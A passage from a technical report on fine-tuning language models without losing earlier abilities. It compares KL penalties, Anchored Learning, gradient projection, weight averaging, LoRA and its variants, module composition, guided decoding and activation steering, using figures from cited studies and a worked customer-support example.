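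By the earlier operation counts, one pass of PG-SFT takes about 1.7 times as much computation as SFT, because the base model processes every session with and without hints. A support conversation also has fewer distinct actions than a coding session, so the company would have to work out what its hints should be.

### Penalising drift on the right text

All of these methods restrain the model on the new training data. Its French and coding can still degrade, because they share weights with the support replies.

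The company can instead compute the penalty on text that represents the old abilities, as Meng and colleagues did with Wikitext. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) also uses this approach when teaching models a made-up word from a small synthetic dataset. At each update, the researchers drew 100 sentences from a pool of 10,000, taken from Wikipedia and books, and penalised any change in the model's predictions on them.

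*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, so this kind of penalty is the natural remedy. The paper gives two reasons why the penalty cannot remove forgetting altogether. First, a model has limited capacity, so at some point it cannot retain everything it learned earlier and also learn the new material. Second, even with ample capacity, forgetting depends on the optimiser: a low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs many more steps.

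### A target that moves

A fixed penalty keeps pulling the model back even after it has learned something useful. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, propose a moving target instead, which they call Anchored Learning. It has four steps:

1. Run ordinary SFT and freeze the result.
2. Go back to the base model, and mix its predictions with those of the SFT model to make a target.
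3. Train the model towards that target for a few passes over the data.
4. Mix the updated model's predictions with the SFT model's to make the next target, and repeat.

If both models have equal weight in the mixture, each round halves the remaining distance. Suppose the base model is abusive 10% of the time and the SFT model 1%. With perfect training, the rate after each of five rounds would be 5.5%, 3.3%, 2.1%, 1.6% and 1.3%.

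Wang and colleagues prove that each target is close to the current model. When the mixture averages probabilities, KL(target ‖ current) is at most α × KL(SFT ‖ current), where α is the SFT model's share. This limits the change at each step but not the total change. Under their theory, the process ends at the SFT model, which is the model that showed forgetting. Any protection must therefore come from stopping before that point or from reaching different weights that give similar answers on the training prompts and better ones elsewhere. The theory does not cover the second possibility.

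The experiments used five rounds of five passes. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on two target tasks, synthetic mathematics problems (iGSM) and instruction following (IFEval). "Other tests" is the average score on six tests of knowledge, code and arithmetic. All figures are percentages.

| Training | iGSM | Other tests | IFEval | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 57.1 | 39.8 | 57.1 |
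| SFT | 100.0 | 1.7 | 69.4 | 51.6 |
| SFT, learning rate ten times lower | 93.0 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT with KL penalty, λ = 0.2 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 | 53.3 | 65.2 | 54.2 |

The abstract gives Anchored Learning's accuracy on iGSM as 75.2%, but the paper's tables give 93.6% for this model and 99.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

Plain SFT on iGSM destroyed nearly all of the model's other abilities, so almost any restraint looks good beside it. SFT with a lower learning rate is the fairer comparison, and it avoided most of the loss without a new method. Anchored Learning scored 3.7 points higher than this baseline on the other tests. When the training task was IFEval, the lower rate preserved slightly more than Anchored Learning did, but the model barely learned the task. Wang and colleagues do not report results for an intermediate learning rate.

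Anchored Learning had a clearer advantage over low-rate SFT when the same model was trained on three tasks in a row. After all three, accuracy on iGSM, the first task, was 70.0% with Anchored Learning and 33.0% with low-rate SFT, while the two methods scored almost the same on the other tests. A company that retrains its model with each new product might care more about this result than about the single-task ones.

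Wang and colleagues put the overhead at 1.5 to 2 times the cost of SFT. That figure seems to leave out the SFT run in the first step, which the company would also have to pay for.

### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

The gradient of a loss points in the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If g is the gradient of a reference loss, such as the loss on French text, then a small change Δ in the weights changes that loss by approximately the dot product g · Δ. If Δ is at right angles to g, the reference loss stays the same to first order.

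The trainer can therefore take the gradient s of the safety loss and subtract whatever part of it lies along g:

s′ = s − (s · u) u, where u = g / |g|

Among all directions at right angles to g, stepping against s′ lowers the safety loss fastest.

Suppose that both gradients have length 1 and that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. With g = (1, 0), the safety gradient is s = (0.9, 0.436), and projection leaves s′ = (0, 0.436). The squared length falls from 1 to 0.19, so a step at the same learning rate lowers the safety loss only 19% as much. Matching the original progress takes a learning rate about 5.3 times as high, which moves the weights 2.3 times as far.

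In this example, the projection also removes a useful part of the update. The cosine is +0.9, so the step that lowers the safety loss also lowers the reference loss. A step raises the reference loss only when the cosine is negative, but plain projection removes the shared component whether the cosine is positive or negative.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies this idea to safety training in a method called OGPSA. The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. They computed reference gradients on about 200 examples each from UltraFeedback (for helpfulness) and HaluEval (for truthfulness), and recomputed them every 30 steps in SFT and every five in DPO.

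The table shows the SFT results for Qwen on two safety tests, StrongReject and WildChat, and on short factual questions (SimpleQA), MMLU and IFEval. Higher scores are better on all five.

| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 64.2 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| SFT with 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 26.6 | 3.5 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
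| SFT, weights averaged with the original | 66.7 | 45.6 | 2.2 | 72.6 | 61.7 |
| SFT with projection | 87.4 | 57.6 | 3.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 |

Projection recovered most of the lost instruction following but reduced safety by 3.1 points on StrongReject and 6.6 on WildChat. It recovered almost none of the loss on AdvGLUE, a test with deliberately altered text. The AdvGLUE score was 77.6 before training, 69.5 after SFT and 69.7 with projection.

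The paper's headline figure makes the method look better than these rows do. It averages the percentage change on ten benchmarks, and projection raises that average from 33.9% to 39.1%. SimpleQA has a large effect on the average because a fall from 3.33% to 0.79% correct counts as a 76% loss. Projection's better SimpleQA score adds 8.5 points, more than the whole 5.2-point gain. Without SimpleQA, plain SFT would average higher than SFT with projection, mostly because of its higher WildChat score. After SFT followed by DPO, projection raises the average from 34.0% to 42.7%, and SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 points of that increase. The researchers do advise readers to look at the separate benchmarks.

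Projection also protects only what the reference data covers. In the DPO experiments, helpfulness data alone left SimpleQA at 1.9%, while truthfulness data alone raised it to 3.2% but lowered IFEval. The company would therefore need reference examples of both French and code.

Projection lengthened training by 61%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although the number of input tokens rose by only 11%. Training with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes, but general text made up about 84% of that baseline's tokens, whereas Bethune and colleagues found that 1% replay was often enough. Each reference direction also has one number per trained weight, so it takes up 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision.

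### Why the guarantee fades

The reference loss is guaranteed to stay the same only for an infinitely small step. Real steps also have a second-order effect, which depends on the curvature of the loss.

If the reference loss is ½r², where r is the distance from the starting weights, the model starts at the minimum, where the reference gradient is zero and there is nothing to remove. A hundred steps of length 0.01 in a straight line take the model to r = 1, where the loss is 0.5. A model that is already good at its old tasks may be near such a minimum, and its measured gradients there are mostly sampling noise.

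Now suppose the trainer recomputes the reference gradient before every step. Each new step is at right angles to the line back to the start, so it adds 0.01² to r². After a hundred steps, r² is 0.01 and the loss is 0.005. The damage still grows, but recomputing the gradient makes it grow in proportion to the number of steps instead of the square of that number.

The ablations in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* are fairly consistent with this. In the DPO runs, the SimpleQA score was 1.6% without projection, 1.5% with reference gradients computed once at the start, and 3.4% when they were recomputed every five steps. Recomputing them every two steps raised the score only to 3.5% and lowered the IFEval score from 63.4% to 59.9%.

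The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately. Unless the trainer accounts for this, the actual step may no longer be at right angles to the reference gradient.

### Averaging the weights afterwards

The last approach leaves training alone. Once it is over, the company takes the original weights θ₀ and the tuned weights θ₁ and computes

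θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

Here α is the earlier multiplier m on a finished weight update, limited to values between 0 (the original model) and 1 (the tuned model). One training run gives the company as many candidate models as it wants to test, and computing each one doesn't require a GPU. The finished model has the same size and speed as the original.

Lin, Lin and colleagues argued for weight averaging in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023, published at EMNLP 2024). They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on its own highest-scoring replies to make it helpful and harmless. As its reward rose, its reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got worse. They compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights and penalties on changes to the outputs. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and these abilities than nearly all of them at every setting.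 It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times as large as the alignment data.

They found that the effect of averaging varies by layer. Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the old abilities, perhaps because both depend on the same basic features of words. Their refined version gives each third of the network its own α and picks the three values that maximise reward while keeping their mean fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, this brought small gains in win rate against GPT-4 (from 8.1% to 9.3%), reading comprehension (from 37.5 to 38.9) and translation (from 36.6 to 37.2).

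### Can an average beat both models?

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) averaged the weights of pretrained models with those of their instruction-tuned versions, and measured calibration as well as accuracy. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Instruction tuning raised Gemma-3-12B's calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%.

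Some of the averaged models beat both parents. With Llama-3.1-8B, an α of 0.7 scored 33.0% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the tuned one. The calibration error fell from 0.320 to 0.065. This drop is more convincing than the GPQA gain, because a lead of 1.5 points over the better parent is small and picking the best of several values of α on the test itself inflates the top score. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best average beat the tuned parent by more than four points, but the pretrained parent also beat the tuned one, by 2.6 and 1.6 points respectively.

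Interpolating between two models' weights is not guaranteed to produce a good model at any point between them. A network multiplies the outputs of one layer by the weights of the next, so averaging two good sets of weights can give a bad one. For example, suppose a network's output is the product of two weights. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give 1, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives 1.56. Fine-tuned models usually stay close enough to their starting point to avoid the largest errors of this kind. Hu and colleagues offer a geometric account of why, but no formal theory of when an average will outperform both of the models it combines.

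*L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports uneven results from interpolating between the weights before and after SFT. Its 135-million-parameter model averaged 41.41% over six tests before SFT and 41.37% after it. An α of 0.875 gave 41.50%, while 0.75 gave 41.33%, lower than either endpoint. The paper rightly says that differences this small do not establish a benefit. Hu and colleagues also found small models more erratic than large ones.

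However, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting. They measured forgetting by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. If a model forgets 10% of the answers and learns a different 10%, its average score stays the same, but this count includes the lost 10%. The finding need not contradict Hu and colleagues, since an averaged model could lose many answers but gain even more.

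The best ratio also varies widely. Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which keeps a fifth of the update. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default, yet their best results with Llama were at 0.7 and 0.9. *MergeBench* (2025), which tests ways of merging specialised models, finds that keeping a smaller share of the update causes less forgetting. But a share small enough to protect French may be too small to keep the model polite.

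Averaging has looked weakest on safety. In the Qwen experiment above, it recovered 63% of the instruction following lost during SFT, but lost 52% of the gain on StrongReject. Hu and colleagues likewise found that toxicity rose as their models moved towards the pretrained version, and they warn developers to repeat all their safety tests on any averaged model they choose. Averaging would also reduce the company model's product knowledge along with its politeness, since both are in the same update.

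Averaging is therefore most useful when training has overshot the target. Suppose the tuned model is abusive 0.1% of the time, the original 10%, and the company can accept 1%. If the log-odds of abuse change linearly between the two sets of weights, an α of 0.51 is enough, so the company can drop almost half of the update. If the tuned model only just reaches 1%, any averaging would raise the rate above the limit.

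## Training fewer parameters

Averaging discards part of an update after training has already changed every weight. LoRA restricts the update from the start, because the only change it can make to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W at rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

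The earlier correction that measures one pattern v in a layer's input and adds another pattern u to its output is a LoRA correction of rank 1. Rank 16 allows 16 such pairs, and an input at right angles to all 16 measured patterns gets no correction. If the representation of a French sentence pointed in a random direction, only about 0.4% of its squared length would lie in the space spanned by the measured patterns. Low rank therefore makes interference less likely, but interference is still possible because representations are not random, and the patterns learned in training may well be ones that French text shares with support conversations.

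### Memory falls much more than computation

Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB of memory, or 16 bytes per weight. A frozen weight takes only two bytes because it has no gradient or running averages to store, so the frozen model takes 14 GB. A rank-16 correction to every attention and feed-forward matrix in Llama-2-7B has about 40 million numbers, which take another 0.64 GB at 16 bytes each. The total is 14.6 GB, less than a seventh of the memory for full fine-tuning. QLoRA, a variant that stores the frozen weights in about four bits each, reduces the 14 GB to 3.5 GB. These totals exclude the activations stored for the backward pass, and LoRA saves little memory on those.

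LoRA also reduces the memory needed for a KL penalty. The trainer can switch off LoRA's correction to get the base model's probabilities, so it doesn't need a second 14 GB copy of the model.

Computation falls much less. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts the operations for one token and one weight matrix of width d. Ordinary training takes three steps of d² multiplications each:

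1. The forward pass multiplies the input by W.
2. The backward pass sends the error signal through W to the layer before.
3. The trainer computes the gradient for W itself.

LoRA skips only the third step, because the error signal still has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the corrections in earlier ones. B and A add 6dr multiplications, so the cost relative to full fine-tuning is

(2d² + 6dr) / 3d² = 2/3 + 2r/d

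With d at 4,096, this is 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured value of about 65%. The saving is smaller in reinforcement learning, because generating the samples takes as much compute as before. By the earlier counts, sampling and training together take about 6 operations per parameter instead of 8, a saving of a quarter.

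### How much can a small correction learn?

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning, trying several learning rates for each. On two datasets of instructions and reasoning, high-rank LoRA reduced the loss about as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept up at first but then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. The lab attributes this to a small correction running out of capacity.

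According to the same article, networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising typical fine-tuning text takes about 1 bit per token. By this rough estimate, the 40 million parameters of a rank-16 correction could hold about 80 million tokens, far more than most companies' product manuals contain.

But the estimate of how much a correction can memorise is a poor guide to its performance. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. After four passes through the data, the model solved 35.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with rank 16, 41.7% with rank 64 and 49.8% with rank 256. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight passes. By the estimate, a rank-64 correction, with about 160 million numbers, could have memorised the dataset four times over, but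 it scored eight points less than full fine-tuning.

The two studies may differ partly because Thinking Machines Lab measured loss, while Biderman and colleagues counted working programs. Models with a small difference in loss can differ more in their finished answers. Both groups agree that LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning when there is a lot to learn. In Biderman and colleagues' study, LoRA at rank 256 reached 22.4% on HumanEval after 20 billion tokens of Python code, while full fine-tuning reached 26.3%.

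LoRA also needs different settings from full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate was about ten times higher for LoRA. Corrections to the attention matrices alone did worse than corrections to the feed-forward matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. A company that reused its settings from full fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work. Hugging Face's guide, named *LoRA Without Regret* after the Thinking Machines article, explains how to reproduce the results with Hugging Face's training software.

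### Does LoRA forget less only because it learns less?

Biderman and colleagues measured retention as average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. After instruction tuning on code, the score was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. Random guessing would score about 0.33, so the LoRA model was more than twice as far above chance as the fully fine-tuned model. For mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 with full fine-tuning.

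A model that changes little will also forget little, so these scores need to be compared with how much each model learned. On code, the rank-64 model also learned less than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 is the fairer comparison, because it matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. On mathematics, full fine-tuning gave a slightly better trade-off. With billions of tokens of mathematical web pages as training data, full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on school mathematics problems and LoRA reached 20.3%, while their retention scores were similar, at 0.613 and 0.616. Biderman and colleagues cautiously conclude that LoRA may offer a better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

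Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model from 2019, on six tasks using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The two methods reached about the same accuracy on each task, but full fine-tuning worsened the model's predictions on its pretraining text more than LoRA did. Learning less therefore cannot explain why LoRA forgot less, at least in this setting.

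LoRA's advantage depended on the settings. With high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Setting the scaling constant α to twice the rank caused less forgetting than fixing it at 8, but accuracy on the new task was the same, so a company that chose its settings by task accuracy alone could not detect the difference.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues trace the forgetting to a particular kind of change in the weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

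W = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into parts. Each part measures how much of a pattern v is in the input and adds a pattern u to the output in proportion, scaled by the part's strength σ. The patterns are called singular vectors. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing parts. LoRA often added strong new parts whose patterns resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call intruder dimensions.

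In RoBERTa, the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 across learning rates and training lengths. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. To test for a causal link, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix after training. In a Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%.

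They also weakened original parts of similar strength, which made forgetting worse, as expected, because those parts hold what the model learned in pretraining. An intruder is a piece of the fine-tuning update, and shrinking the whole update, as weight averaging does, also tends to reduce forgetting. A stricter control would shrink an equally large piece of the update that contains no intruder.

Intruders also accumulated when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each correction into the weights before starting the next. LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks did worst. Merging one correction on top of another is therefore risky for a company that updates its model for every new product. It could keep the corrections separate, or retrain the original model each time on the old and new manuals together.

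### LoRA against newer adapters

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compares LoRA with five alternatives. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately. PiSSA starts its correction from the strongest parts of W, and MiLoRA from the weakest. OFT and HRA multiply W instead of adding a correction to it, OFT by a rotation and HRA by a series of reflections.

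The researchers chose a learning rate for each method separately and trained every version three times. Few earlier comparisons were this careful. Of the 64 papers they reviewed, only nine clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and the main method it was compared with.

LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of 12 settings: four of six for mathematics, both for coding, and three of four for teaching an image model to draw a particular cat. This table gives the coding results for Llama-3.1-8B. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests scored in percent, and forgetting is the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, in nats per token.

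| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 50.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0 | 54.8 | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8 | 56.1 | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.6 | 55.6 | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8 | 54.1 | 0.023 |
| OFT | 39.0 | 54.4 | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 53.9 | 0.043 |

PiSSA caused four times as much forgetting as LoRA. It solved about six more of the 164 problems in HumanEval+ but did slightly worse on MBPP+. DoRA looks like a reasonable alternative, since its average task score was higher than LoRA's in 10 of 14 comparisons, though it usually caused a little more forgetting.

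One of the exceptions supports the warning about learning rates. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and the smallest corrections, LoRA reached its best accuracy at a high learning rate, where it forgot more than any of the other five adapters. LoRA's nine wins were also only against other adapters, so they are not evidence that it retains more than full fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also found that, for every method, restoring the strongest parts of the original matrices reduced forgetting more than restoring the middle or weakest parts. With LoRA, this lowered mathematics accuracy by one point on Qwen. On Llama, it removed about half of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 27 points, so the changes that caused much of the forgetting also produced much of the mathematics accuracy. Repairing a LoRA model after training may therefore sometimes lower task accuracy more than it did in the experiment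 with intruder dimensions.

### Why tiny ranks are enough for reinforcement learning

In supervised training on large datasets, a low LoRA rank can limit what a model learns. Thinking Machines Lab found no such limit in reinforcement learning. On two sets of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy with rank-1 LoRA as with full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning, which could reduce the number of trial runs needed. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave similar learning curves for both methods.

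The lab had expected this because a policy-gradient update carries so little information about what the oracle rewards. Each reply's update is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. The gradient depends only on the model and the reply, so all the information about the oracle is in the advantage, a single number. With a pass-or-fail reward, that is about one bit per reply, regardless of length. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 samples each supplies at most 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 correction to the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters.

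The company's case also needs little capacity, even with the 1.6 million verdicts counted earlier. A verdict carries an average of 0.47 bits when 10% of replies are abusive and 0.02 bits when 0.2% are. All the verdicts together carry less than 750,000 bits, while a rank-1 correction to Llama-2-7B has 2.5 million parameters.

This argument limits how much the model can learn about the oracle, but not how complicated a change in the weights it might need to act on what it learns. One bit is enough to choose between replying in English and replying in French, but a model that knew no French would need far more than a rank-1 correction to act on the choice. The argument is more convincing for politeness, because the company's model already answers most furious customers politely and only has to do so more often. The steering experiments by Xu and colleagues fit this view, since a LoRA correction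 to a single layer was enough to bring out many concepts.

The one-bit limit also applies only to methods that learn from a single score per reply. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, and SFT on the manuals has to teach facts the model has never seen. For both, the company should try more than one rank and check control and retention at each.

### Private data and other weaknesses

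Support conversations contain names, phone numbers and order numbers, and a model tuned on them may repeat these details to strangers. The standard defence is differentially private training, which caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise so that no single conversation can affect the weights much. Das and colleagues found that it takes 1.33 times as much computation as full fine-tuning and about twice as much as LoRA. It also takes more memory.

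One study compared LoRA, private training and full fine-tuning on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using simulated support chats and synthetic biographies. It measured privacy by the model's loss on sensitive tokens in the training data, where a higher loss means less memorisation, and utility by the loss on ordinary tokens in new text.

Models memorised the most under full fine-tuning. LoRA protected the sensitive tokens about as well as private training for most of the run, and the larger models predicted ordinary text better with LoRA than with private training. LoRA's protection weakened in the larger models as training went on, so the company would have to stop training early and check that the tokens were still protected.

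LoRA also preserved old abilities better. After 50 passes over the support chats, Gemma-2B's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was about 75 points lower with full fine-tuning, 70 with private training and 5 with LoRA. Fifty passes is far more than a company would normally use, which probably exaggerates the gap.

LoRA is still not a replacement for differentially private training where the law or a contract requires a guarantee. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer about one example. Das and colleagues' theorem for LoRA shows only that restricting a gradient to a low-rank space cannot make it longer, which does not limit what the finished model reveals. The theorem also leaves out the learning rate, which is usually about ten times higher for LoRA.

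Other ways of saving computation may weaken a model's security. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) examines training on a small set of selected examples, fine-tuning a pretrained model instead of training from scratch, and simplified reinforcement learning. At matched accuracy, the first two made image models easier to fool and more likely to leak information about their training data. Language models trained with simplified reinforcement learning were more overconfident and forgot more during further training. The study did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so its results do not contradict those on privacy. They are a reason to repeat security tests after any change that reduces the computation used in training.

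### Combining separately trained modules

A rank-16 correction takes up about 80 MB at two bytes per number, so the company could store one for politeness, one for brand voice and one for each product line. If it could combine them freely, it would need ten training runs for ten attributes, rather than the 1,023 needed to train a separate correction for every combination.

Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, trained rank-64 QLoRA modules on tagged text to control sentiment and topic in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then combined the modules without further training by either adding their outputs at each layer, averaging the outputs or averaging the weights.

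Averaging the weights can cancel out what the modules learned. Suppose each thin matrix is a single number, with 1 and 1 in the first module and −1 and −1 in the second. Both products are 1, so the modules do the same thing. Averaging the thin matrices separately gives 0 and 0, so the combined module does nothing.

Adding outputs worked best when all the modules controlled the same attribute. On Llama 3.1 8B, summing the outputs of three sentiment modules produced the requested sentiment 94.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for one module trained on all three datasets. Averaging the same three outputs gave 89.2%. The sum is three times the average, so these two methods differ only in control strength. Part of the gain from summing may therefore come from stronger control, and scaling up a single module's output would test that.

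Controlling sentiment and topic together was much harder. The table gives the percentage of outputs that matched both requests, on kinds of prompts that the modules had not seen in training:

| Model | No module | Sentiment only | Topic only | Both, outputs added | Both, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.2 | 25.7 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 26.4 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
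| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 21.5 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 26.2 |

With two sentiments and four topics, output unrelated to the request would match both its sentiment and its topic 12.5% of the time. The best combination in each row scored less than half a point higher than the better single module on two models and lower on the third.

Each module also lost some control over its own attribute when the two were combined. On Llama 3.1 with one set of short prompts, sentiment control succeeded 89.5% of the time with the sentiment module alone and 75.6% once Lorandi and Belz added the topic module's outputs. Topic control fell from 66.5% to 58.2%. A politeness module that passed its tests alone could fail them once the company adds a brand-voice module, so the company would have to test every combination it uses.

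Running several modules at once is a smaller problem. The computation grows with the number of modules, as Lorandi and Belz point out, but a rank-64 correction adds only about 2% to the operations per token in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the corrections' products B A to W once, before generation, avoids even this extra computation. It gives the same result as adding the corrections' outputs, apart from rounding errors if the weights are stored in four bits.

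The experiment did not include a module trained on text labelled for both sentiment and topic, so it is unclear how much of the poor joint control comes from combining modules and how much from the difficulty of the task.

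## Control at inference time and edits derived from it

Even a small LoRA correction needs a training run. The company could instead leave the weights unchanged and control the model while it generates text, by adding instructions to the prompt, reweighting the probabilities of the next token or changing the model's activations. Researchers have also used what they learned from changing activations to edit weights directly and to protect a model during fine-tuning.

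### Prompts and guide models

A prompt is the simplest control. The company puts "Stay courteous, whatever the customer says" before every conversation, and the model's probabilities shift because they depend on all the text so far. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), prompts that steer a model towards a concept average 93 tokens. Processing 93 extra tokens before writing a 300-token reply adds about 31% to the operations for that reply. Software can process an unchanging prompt once and reuse the result, which removes most of this extra computation. However, the model may not follow the prompt, especially when the customer's own words conflict with it.

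Guided decoding is stricter. A second model, the guide, scores each possible next token, and the software changes the main model's probabilities accordingly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule:

new probability ∝ p(token) × exp( w × r )

Here r is the guide's score for the reply so far with that token added, and w is the control strength. This is exponential tilting, applied one token at a time. Suppose the model gives "idiot" a probability of 20% and "sir" 80%, and the guide scores them −3 and 0. The probability of "idiot" falls to 1.2% with w = 1 and to 0.06% with w = 2. When NADO acts during generation, it is a guide of this general kind.

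The amount of computation depends on how the guide produces its scores. *MAVIS* (2025) explains that exact reweighting requires a value for every possible next token, so some methods score only the most probable tokens, and others use the guide only between chunks of text. A guide one-tenth the size of the main model that runs separately for each of 20 candidate tokens does twice as much computation as the main model.

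*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this by using a small language model as the guide, because one pass gives its probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The paper points out that a developer may be able to fine-tune a model with 1 or 7 billion parameters but not one with 70 billion. A 7-billion-parameter guide adds only about 10% to the larger model's operations per token. Someone still has to train the guide, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a common drawback of the approach.

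### When training becomes cheaper

Let T be the computation for training the main model, G the computation for preparing a guide, N the number of parameters in the main model and g the guide's size as a fraction of N. The guide adds 2gN operations to every generated token, so the two approaches cost the same after

tokens = (T − G) / (2gN)

The company in the earlier example has a 7-billion-parameter model and samples 32 replies of 32 tokens for each of 50,000 prompts, or 51.2 million tokens. Reinforcement learning takes 8N operations per token, or 2.9 × 10¹⁸ in total. A guide one-tenth the size, trained on the same samples, takes 2N per token for sampling and 0.6N for training, or 9.3 × 10¹⁷ in total.

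The guide therefore saves 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations at the start and adds 1.4 billion for every token generated. The totals are equal after about 1.4 billion tokens, or 4.6 million replies of 300 tokens. A company that sends 10,000 replies a day would reach that point in about 15 months. The earlier alternative of generating four replies and sending the least toxic lost its advantage after 220,000 replies.

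A guide as large as the main model saves no computation at any volume, because it takes as much to train as the main model and then doubles the work of generation. SFT on one written reply per prompt takes 6.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, about a fourteenth of what the small guide takes to prepare. If SFT controls abuse well enough, the company has no computational reason to build a guide.

### Difference-of-means steering, step by step

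Activation steering adds almost no computation. Early versions took the difference in activations between two opposing prompts, and later ones averaged over many examples to get a more stable direction, according to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026). To make a politeness vector, the company would:

1. Collect two sets of replies to similar customers, one polite and one abusive.
2. Run the model on every reply and record its activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the reply.
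3. Average the results within each set.
4. Subtract the abusive average from the polite one, which gives the steering vector v.
5. Add α × v to the activations at that layer whenever the model generates a token, where α is the control strength.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two polite replies give (3, 2) and (5, 0), which average (4, 1), and two abusive replies give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 0). The second number varies within each set but has the same average in both, so it cancels. With α = 0.5, steering adds half the vector to an activation, which turns (2, 4) into (3.5, 4).

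Averaging cancels only the features that both sets share equally. If the polite replies are also longer or more formal, v will include length and formality. The basic method also adds the same vector to every token, including those in replies that were already polite.

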